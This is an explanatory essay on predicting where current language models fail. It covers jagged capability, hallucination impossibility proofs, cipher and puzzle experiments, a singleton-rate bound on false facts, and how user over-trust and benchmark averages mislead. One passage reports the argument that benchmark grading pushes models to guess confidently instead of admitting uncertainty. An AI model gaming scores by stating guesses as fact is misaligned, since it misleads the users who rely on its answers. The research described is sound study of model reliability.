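# Predicting where and why current AI systems fail

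## What it takes to say in advance where an AI system will fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next. Such models underlie today's chatbots, coding assistants and research tools. They solve some problems that take specialists a day but fail on some that most adults can solve at a glance. Researchers call this jagged capability, meaning that the models' strengths and weaknesses do not follow what people find hard or easy. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits the related phrase "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School.

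The usual illustration comes from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) compares results from a mathematics contest and a clock-reading test. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit, while the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, gave the right time in 50.6% of cases, against 90.1% for people. (The full chapter, Stanford HAI (2026), gives the model's figure as 50.1%.) The two results probably came from different systems. The index attributes the clock result only to "the top model", which halfbuilt.pages.dev (2026), a weak source, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The example therefore describes the state of the field better than it describes any single system.

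AI systems have improved on hard problems since then. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert almost a day. People still complain about failures on easy tasks. The newsletter essay *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) gives a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, that a later version solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

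People who give work to an AI system want to know which tasks it will get wrong. A constructive account of failure is a theory meant to provide a method for constructing tasks the system will fail, and to explain why it will fail them, before anyone tests it.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers train the model on next-token prediction. They feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. To get an answer from the trained model, a program gives it a question, picks a probable next token, appends that token to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

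Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a miniature version of the process. The 15 puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame, and the player puts them in order by sliding them through the one empty square. Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens. The first sixteen tokens of a sentence give the starting board, each later token gives the next tile to move, and a full stop marks the solved board. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia trained a small model only on the resulting sentences. On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves in 2,996 cases and solved two more with different moves. It cannot have stored the answers, because more than ten trillion boards exist.

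Commercial models go through further training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the result to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). A prediction that treats such a model only as an imitator of text may therefore miss abilities that later training added. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a long calculation can spread over many tokens.

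An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as a web search or code to run, receives the result as new text, and continues from there. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its jobs as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. The harness can substantially affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A prediction about "Astra" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the harness.

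### Lists, averages, proofs and constructions

Most writing about AI failures records errors that somebody has already observed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys this literature and sorts failures by the type of reasoning involved and by whether they seem to stem from the architecture, belong to one field of application, or appear only when the wording of a task changes slightly. According to the survey, a simple test usually reveals a glaring failure, and larger evaluations then confirm it. The survey also discusses causes, but a catalogue that starts from observed errors and then looks for explanations offers little help in predicting whether a system will fail at an untried task.

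Lists of known failures also go out of date. When ClockBench appeared, The Decoder reported a best score of 13.3%, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* had a model from Alibaba at 39.4%, and the AI Index then recorded a score of about 50%. The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collects mistakes by models of early 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.5, and says that training on the listed tasks would certainly remove the errors. It questions whether systems whose other training did not carry over to such simple tasks can handle novel reasoning at all.

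An average score has the opposite defect, because it covers a whole test but doesn't show which problems a system will fail. Astra scored 98% on the physics test, and it would have scored the same whichever one of the 50 problems it had missed. The problem it did miss asked for a differential equation to match a given curve, and the wording was ambiguous. No other model in the test solved it either.

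Mathematics offers a third kind of statement, a proof that some failure must exist. The best-known case is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In ordinary usage a hallucination is a plausible but false output. Xu and colleagues define it more strictly. They imagine a world in which every possible input has exactly one correct output, fixed by a function f, and any model that fails to reproduce f everywhere hallucinates. They then put all models, at every stage of their training, into one numbered sequence h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs into another, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. For each number i they look at what model hᵢ outputs for input sᵢ, and define the correct answer as something else:

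f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i.

Each model hᵢ in the sequence is now wrong on input sᵢ. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, f differs from every entry on the diagonal. In a second version, f(sᵢ) differs from the outputs of all models from h₀ to hᵢ, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't identify a task that anyone would ask a model to do. Suppose that input 7 is a request for the sum of two and two, and that model 7 outputs "4". The construction then defines some other string as correct. The function f doesn't have to agree with arithmetic or geography, because it is defined only to differ from the models.

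Xu and colleagues also list recognisable problems on which they expect errors, such as writing out every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet, or deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. These examples come from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and not from the diagonal argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the list doubles with every added letter and eventually becomes too long for any model whose computing time grows more slowly. This is closer to a method for predicting failures and explaining them, but it does not give the n at which a particular model begins to fail. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out errors on problems within a model's computational reach. They also hold that the main theorem does not apply to models that receive outside information from databases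 or search engines, as agents commonly do.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model may fail on infinitely many inputs and still hardly ever fail in use. Texts longer than a billion characters, for example, form an infinite set, but users almost never type one. Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal result and strengthen it slightly. They also prove that, given some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that if a model fails often in practice, the cause is its data or its algorithm. Their theorem concerns what sufficient data could achieve and gives no error rate for any existing product. But it does mean that the diagonal argument doesn't explain everyday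 mistakes, and that the reasons for them have to be found in how particular systems were developed.

### The parts of a constructive claim

A full constructive claim has five parts: a recipe for generating instances, a reason, a comparison condition, a predicted effect size, and the system it applies to. We can state all five exactly for a weakness in Bhatia's puzzle model. Given a board one move from the solution, the model made a few moves, tried to shift a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost when the board was already in order and the right response was to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

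The recipe is to scramble a solved board by only a few moves. The resulting boards form a task family, and each board is an instance. They share a short distance to the solution, which is their task structure, meaning the features of a task that stay the same when its wording and subject change. The reason to expect failure is that nearly solved boards are out-of-distribution, or unlike the data on which the model trained. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards would contain, on average, a third of one such board. Thoroughly scrambled boards serve as the comparison, and the effect is a fall from 99.9% on random boards to failure on the two easiest ones. The prediction applies to this one small model. If its training data included enough nearly solved boards, the reason would no longer hold, and the prediction shouldn't either.

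Bhatia presents the failure before the explanation, but the explanation uses only facts that were available before the test. Those facts were available because Bhatia had generated every training board. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data this way, and the puzzle model never went through reinforcement learning, so the case shows what a constructive claim looks like more than it supports one about ChatGPT.

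The newsletter article *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* tries the same thing for models in actual use. One of its three findings is that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, read a dial almost perfectly when the tip of the pointer reaches the labels, but that accuracy collapses when the pointer stops short. The model then has to extend the line outward, which it often gets wrong. This is why a short hour hand is harder to read than a long minute hand. The article predicts the same trouble with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. A claim about pointers is therefore more useful than a list entry such as "fails at clocks", because it also applies to instruments that were not in the original test. It can be tested with a matched pair, which is two tasks that differ only in the feature said to cause failure. In this case, the pair would be the same dial drawn once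 with a long needle and once with a short one.

Many published expectations lack some of the five parts. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that he suspected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and better performance in domains where answers can be verified (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He names a system, makes a comparison, and hints at a reason by emphasizing verifiable answers. But he gives no rule for which tasks count as open-ended and no figure for how much worse the model should do on them, so almost any result could pass as confirmation.

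Marcus's remark is a comparative prediction, a claim that a system does worse on one kind of task than on another. An impossibility prediction makes the stronger claim that a given kind of system cannot do a task at all. A single success by a system of that kind refutes it. Failures support it only weakly, because better elicitation (prompting, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance) may reveal an ability that the first test missed. A proof gives stronger support, but its scope is narrow. Quanta Magazine describes a proof that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, cannot solve a certain task that requires combining facts if it has only one layer and too few parameters. Modern models have scores of layers, and what the proof implies for them is unclear.

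The comparative predictions that researchers derive from next-token training usually have the form "X is harder than Y", and such a claim can stay true while a system improves. Suppose one model reads 95% of long needles and 60% of short ones, and its successor reads 99% and 90%. Both results fit the prediction, though the gap has shrunk from 35 points to 9. A comparative prediction should therefore state how large the difference will be, because otherwise it can remain correct after the difference has become too small to matter.

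### Why averages and expectations mislead

Users probably need more than benchmark scores and common sense to predict where an AI system will fail, since the evidence suggests that neither is a reliable guide.

A model's average accuracy can hide the cases where it almost always fails. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way each symbol on an eye-test chart pointed. Gemini, in its fast mode, got 43% of the symbols right overall, but essentially 0% on a chart where every symbol pointed up. Claude's fast mode also scored essentially 0% on that chart, while GPT read it almost perfectly. The errors clustered on one direction, right for Gemini and down for Claude. Asking again would not have exposed the problem, because Gemini's answers were 96% consistent with one another.

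People also choose which tasks to give a model based on what they believe it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalize this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Let t(x) be 1 if a model answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise. A benchmark fixes each question's share p(x) and yields the average Σ p(x)·t(x). In use, the score that counts is Σ h(x)·t(x), where h(x) is the share of question x among the questions people choose to give that model.

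The two scores can rank models differently. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Another answers all of arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model can do everything the first can, so no benchmark with fixed questions can rank it lower. But a user who knows what the first model can do will give it only arithmetic and get only right answers. A user who assumes the second is good at math in general will give it all three subjects and, if the questions are split equally among them, get a third of the answers wrong.

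To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could predict the change from the text of the questions, which suggests that people have consistent habits of inference. Vafa and colleagues then compared these habits with the actual successes of several models. Larger models fared better when mistakes were minor, but when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could fare worse, because a few good answers led people to trust them too widely. GPT-4 is now outdated, but people's habits of inference have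 less reason to have changed.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported a related result in *Nature* the same year, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. Questions that people found easy were, on the whole, easier for the models too. But even after scaling up and further training, there was no range of easy questions where either the models made no mistakes or people could be relied on to catch them. The same researchers later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, which they describe as anecdotal. Wout Schellaert concludes, in an account by the Universitat Politècnica de València, that user supervision does not solve the problem and that high-risk applications need ways to predict a model's performance.

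People who trust an AI system on a task it cannot do can end up doing worse than they would without it. Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can’t Read a Clock* summarises an experiment by Harvard and the Boston Consulting Group with 758 consultants. On tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's ability, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without AI. That figure comes from an early model and a single task, so it is not a reliable estimate for current systems. The same problem could well persist, though, since it requires only that a system fail where its user does not expect it to.

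One remedy is to teach users where a model goes wrong. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023. They used software to find groups of questions that a model often got wrong and describe each group in words, then had participants study the descriptions. The teaching improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model but not with a language model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

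They first checked whether there was anything to teach. For each group of questions, they computed its coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within the group, and its error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Better models may thus leave users less to memorise and fewer errors that a simple warning can prevent.

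The automatic descriptions were weaker. The method from the 2023 study never scored above 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well its descriptions matched known groups, and descriptions rated 3 often left out key aspects. Simply giving another language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with scores often close to 4.

The third problem was how the 2023 study measured success. It counted how many questions the person and the model got right together, which misses the benefit when a person realises that the model will fail on a question but can't answer it either. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 participants when they would use the model, before and after the teaching, and 18 of them became better at anticipating its errors. The participants came from the researchers' own circle and saw the same questions twice, so practice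 may explain part of the gain. Accuracy at anticipating failure rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied a description to questions that it did not fit. A description of failures has to be clear enough for readers to tell which tasks it doesn't cover.

### Scoring predictions about single tasks

Stringham and colleagues could count right and wrong predictions. Many predictors give probabilities instead, including assessors, which are second models that predict whether a given system will succeed on a given instance. Researchers judge these probabilities by two measures that are easy to confuse. For example, a system might solve three of five tasks, and three predictors might each give a probability of success for every task.

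| Task | Outcome | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | success | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | failure | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | success | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | failure | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs. Predictor A orders all of them correctly except tasks 4 and 3, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Predictor B ranks the tasks in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.83.

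Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The system should succeed on about 80% of the tasks to which a predictor assigns 0.8. Checking this properly takes many more than five tasks, but the averages already show a difference between A and B. The true success rate is 0.60, while A's mean forecast is 0.66 and B's is 0.97, so a user who relied on B would check almost nothing. Using the system's average score as the forecast for every task, as predictor C does, makes the mean forecast match the success rate exactly, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair is a tie and ties count half.

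The same arithmetic applies to a theory that correctly predicts which of two kinds of task is harder. Say a system solves 60 of 100 tasks of the kind predicted to be harder and 90 of 100 of the easier kind, a large gap of 30 points. If the theory alone is used to forecast single outcomes, and one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success comes from the easier kind and the failure from the harder in 48% of draws, as predicted. The reverse is true in 8%, and in the remaining 44% both come from the same kind and tie. The AUROC is 0.48 plus half of 0.44, or 0.70, which is a good deal better than guessing but still a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the system with the next task.

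## Predictions drawn from what the model was trained to do

One way to predict which of two tasks will be harder for a language model is to look at what the model was trained to do. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to do this. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. The paper's method comes from cognitive science and biology, where researchers often explain an organism's defects by the problems its ancestors had to solve. For example, some biologists attribute human back pain to walking upright on a spine inherited from four-legged animals. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar defects in language models, which developers train to predict the next token and users then apply to other tasks.

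### From next-token prediction to a forecast

A language model is a neural network, which picks up statistical patterns from examples, and it is trained to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the internet. Its output should therefore reflect how often words occur together on the internet. This is expected when the model continues a news article. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the same statistics would also affect tasks with a single right answer, where the probability of a text should make no difference.

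Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, a model has to output the most probable plain text given the coded text. Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

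The denominator is the same for every candidate answer, so the choice depends on the two factors in the numerator. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate fits the coded message. The prior, P(output), measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong candidate a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no influence. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, and if a wrong candidate gets a likelihood slightly above zero, a high prior can cause it to be chosen.

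Suppose a model is decoding a sentence in which some names "were chanted", and "were changed" is 20 times as common in that position. If the model's likelihoods are 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and it multiplies each by how common the phrase is, "chanted" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "changed" scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it outputs the wrong word. If better training moves the likelihoods to 0.99 and 0.01, the scores become 0.99 and 0.2, and it outputs the right one. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this error when McCoy and colleagues gave it an encoded sentence about names being chanted for security reasons, decoding "chanted" as "changed". On a set of sentences altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more common sentence more often than the correct one.

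A model's accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. It should also be higher on tasks that appear often in the training data, because the model's likelihoods are noisier for tasks with few examples. Accuracy should sometimes be higher when the input is probable, but this effect should be weaker, since neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. The input's probability should matter mainly when the model can answer only if that particular input was in its training data.

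### What the tests on GPT-4 found

McCoy and colleagues tested five models (Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 11 tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and recalling birthdays. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works on any input, so a person who can decode one rot-13 message can probably decode another.

The researchers took probable sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They used software to swap in unlikely words, which made the sentences less probable, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". To test the effect of task frequency, they compared common and rare versions of the same task. One task was Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay".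 Its versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

The results below are for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and are now history.

| Task | What differs | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
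| Translating into Pig Latin | frequency of the version | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The alphabet allows 25 different shifts, all equally complicated. In a large collection of web text, the most common are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which online forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Its errors also fit the derivation. When a model can't decode a message at all, all candidates have nearly equal likelihoods, so the prior determines the answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly decoded one message with a shift of 10 as "To be or not to be".

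*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses this idea to measure a prior directly. In the experiment, small models receive random strings of letters and have to name the shift that produced them. Since the strings contain no message, every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

The results also supported the third prediction. The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect on the birthday task for all five models. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the person has to have appeared in the model's training data.

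The effect of the answer's probability was statistically significant in almost every combination of model and task. One exception was Gemini 1.0, which decoded no ciphers, so there was nothing to compare. The main weakness of the design is that a shuffled sentence is strange in several ways besides its low probability. The "chanted" test is cleaner because the altered sentence is still grammatical. Comparing common and rare cipher shifts comes closest to a true matched pair.

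The theory therefore supplies a recipe, a reason, a comparison and a kind of system, but it doesn't predict whether the gap should be 5 points or 50. The result also doesn't isolate next-token prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do worse on rare tasks.

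They used plain prompts and did not try to elicit the best performance, which is defensible for a comparative prediction as long as both sides of the comparison get the same treatment. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy on ciphers rose, but both effects remained. They also noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. A harness that lets a model write and run a short program may therefore remove the problem altogether, as the theory would predict, because a program's accuracy does not depend on how common its output is.

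### Reasoning models and rare tasks

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on o1's preview version. It decoded 92% of the most probable rot-13 messages and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The answer's probability still affected accuracy even though o1 was much better overall.

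Task frequency mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones. But its scores were so close to 100% that a difference might not have shown, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with "i", and it sorted them into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. They also gave it ciphers with less probable answers, and a shift of 13 was again easier than a shift of 12.

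The length of the chain of thought was a second measure. o1 scored 100% when it built acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but using second letters took far more tokens. On three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the token counts were almost identical.

Later results suggest the frequency effect on simple ciphers has nearly disappeared. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 shifts while developing a method for writing prompts. With a short, plain instruction, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, 98.4%. Even if all of o3-mini's errors fell on the 22 less common shifts, its accuracy on those would be about 98.2%, or 1.8 points below its accuracy on the three common ones.

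Chen and colleagues used single seven-letter words, all from the most probable group, so they did not test the effect that stayed strong in o1. Their results do show how much the prompt matters. When the prompt asked o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its score fell from 98.4% to 24.6%, mainly because its answers were in the wrong format. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not decode the words.

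Strong models still fail at rare tasks when the material is harder. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in different programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages that can in principle express the same programs, the best score was 11.2%, even though the prompt included the language's documentation. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, with up to five attempts and feedback from running its code. Providing three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Without feedback, the models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, such as adding two numbers.

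This fits the theory, since the code-sharing site GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python and at most 2,028 under each of the obscure languages. But the obscure languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra stress. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. If rarity alone set the difficulty, scores should follow the number of projects, and they don't. Whitespace has 125 projects and every model scored zero, while Befunge-98 has 86 and produced the best result. Shakespeare, in which programs look like the script of a play, has only 11, yet GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems in it. Python and Befunge-98, unlike shifts of 13 and 12, are therefore not a matched pair, and the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

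One objection to this approach is that later training now shapes models more than next-token prediction does. In the original study, McCoy and colleagues set later training aside because the next-token phase was much longer. That was a reasonable starting point for GPT-4, but o1's results on rare tasks show that reinforcement learning can remove most of a predicted weakness. After testing o1, the researchers concluded that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a system has had.

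This concession makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. The theory explains o1's high scores by its training in reasoning and its remaining sensitivity to probability by its training in next-token prediction, so either result would have fit. To predict how a new model will behave, the theory would have to specify beforehand which kind of training will dominate on which tasks.

### A model whose training data is fully known

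For commercial models, researchers have to estimate how common a task is from public collections of text. Bhatia could count the examples directly for his 15-puzzle model, which solved almost every scrambled board but failed on nearly solved ones.

The rare shifts in the cipher tests were exactly as complicated as the common ones. Bhatia's test is sharper because its rare boards, the nearly solved ones, are simpler than the common ones. The model should therefore have done best on them if complexity determined difficulty, and worst if frequency did. Bhatia plotted accuracy against the number of moves a board needs. He found near-perfect play at 30 moves or more, where most random boards lie, and a steep drop on easier boards. He notes that human learners show the opposite pattern.

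Even with complete data, a forecaster has to decide what to count. Each of the million training solutions passes through a board one move from the end. In Bhatia's 3,000 test games, the model got past that point and stopped correctly in all but two. But the training data almost certainly never included such a board at the start of a sentence, written out as 16 tokens. A forecaster who counted how often the position occurs would have predicted success, but one who counted how often it occurs as a starting position would have predicted failure. A claim that a task is rare in the training data therefore needs to specify the form in which the task appears.

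### Facts that appear only once

The autoregression study gives no effect size. For one kind of question, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives one, a lower limit on how often a model will state false facts after pre-training. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

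The limit depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of statements in the training data that give a fact found nowhere else in it. Suppose the data contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different little-known person. The singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

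The model may well have learned the two singletons, but they can be used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised the method. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things seen only once, then about 20% of further observations will be of things not in the sample. Here, roughly a fifth of new birthday questions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. The model has no information about those birthdays, so if it guessed among 365 dates it would almost always be wrong.

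The theorem puts this into a formula. Let err be the model's error rate, sr the singleton rate, N the number of training statements, and E the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration and is close to zero for a typical model after pre-training. For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million statements, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the model should give a false date for at least 18% of questions. This minimum falls to about 8% with one million statements, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum above zero. The theorem also shows that this lower bound can't be raised much, because some training method reaches an error rate near sr.

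The result depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that no pattern connects a person's name with the date. The questions must come in the same proportions as in the training data, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors than the formula gives. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training data contains no mistakes and states each fact in only one way, but they expect the error rate to be higher with more realistic data.

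The most important assumption is calibration. The model assigns some answers a probability above a certain threshold (1/364 for birthdays), and δ is the difference between those answers' share of the model's output and their share of the training data. If δ were large, the developers could lower the model's prediction error by scaling those probabilities up or down, and pre-training tends to find such improvements by itself. Reinforcement learning has a different goal and can make calibration worse, as OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 showed.

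*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledges that it gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of published books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Those errors need another explanation. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a poor model rather than to missing facts.

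A model can avoid the limit by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it fails at the original training task because its output looks nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Xu and colleagues among others, that hallucination is inevitable, and argue that only models fresh from pre-training are bound to make such errors.

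However, abstaining doesn't give the user the missing date. Without a search tool, a model can only be right by luck about arbitrary facts that weren't in its training data. False answers and refusals together should therefore still make up roughly the predicted share, and later training can only change the proportion of each.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how benchmarks are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. They propose telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated level of confidence. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so guessing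 is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90%. If their explanation is right, models trained under such a rule should abstain more on obscure facts than models trained under ordinary grading.

### Answers that a program can check

A newer prediction, based on reinforcement learning, also depends on grading. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the AI researcher Jason Wei each argued that models will become strong at tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and will lag on others. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a developer can score a huge number of attempts only if scoring is cheap and reliable. A program can compare a number with the correct one, or run code and check the result. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether a short story is moving. Marcus similarly expected GPT-6 Astra to do better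 where answers can be verified.

The first half of this prediction would be refuted if a model still failed at an easily checked task after developers had trained it intensively on that task. The second half would be in doubt if reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved legal advice or fiction, for example, as much as it improved mathematics and code. Either test would have to compare tasks that are otherwise similar, because checkable tasks often differ from others in length, subject and how common they are in the training data.

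Astra's 49 correct answers to 50 physics problems fit the first half, though a single high score provides no comparison. The results of Sharma and Chopra count against its simplest form, that models succeed whenever answers can be checked. Answers in their benchmark are very easy to check, because a program runs each solution on six test cases and compares the output character by character, yet the models failed almost everywhere.

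A defender can reply that developers have to train on a task, and that nobody has a commercial reason to do so for Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra chose the languages partly for that reason. The reply is plausible, but it changes the prediction, because a forecaster now has to know which checkable tasks a company included in its training, and companies rarely publish this. Researchers could settle the matter for at least one case by training a model on one of these languages with automatic checking and seeing whether the gap to Python closes.

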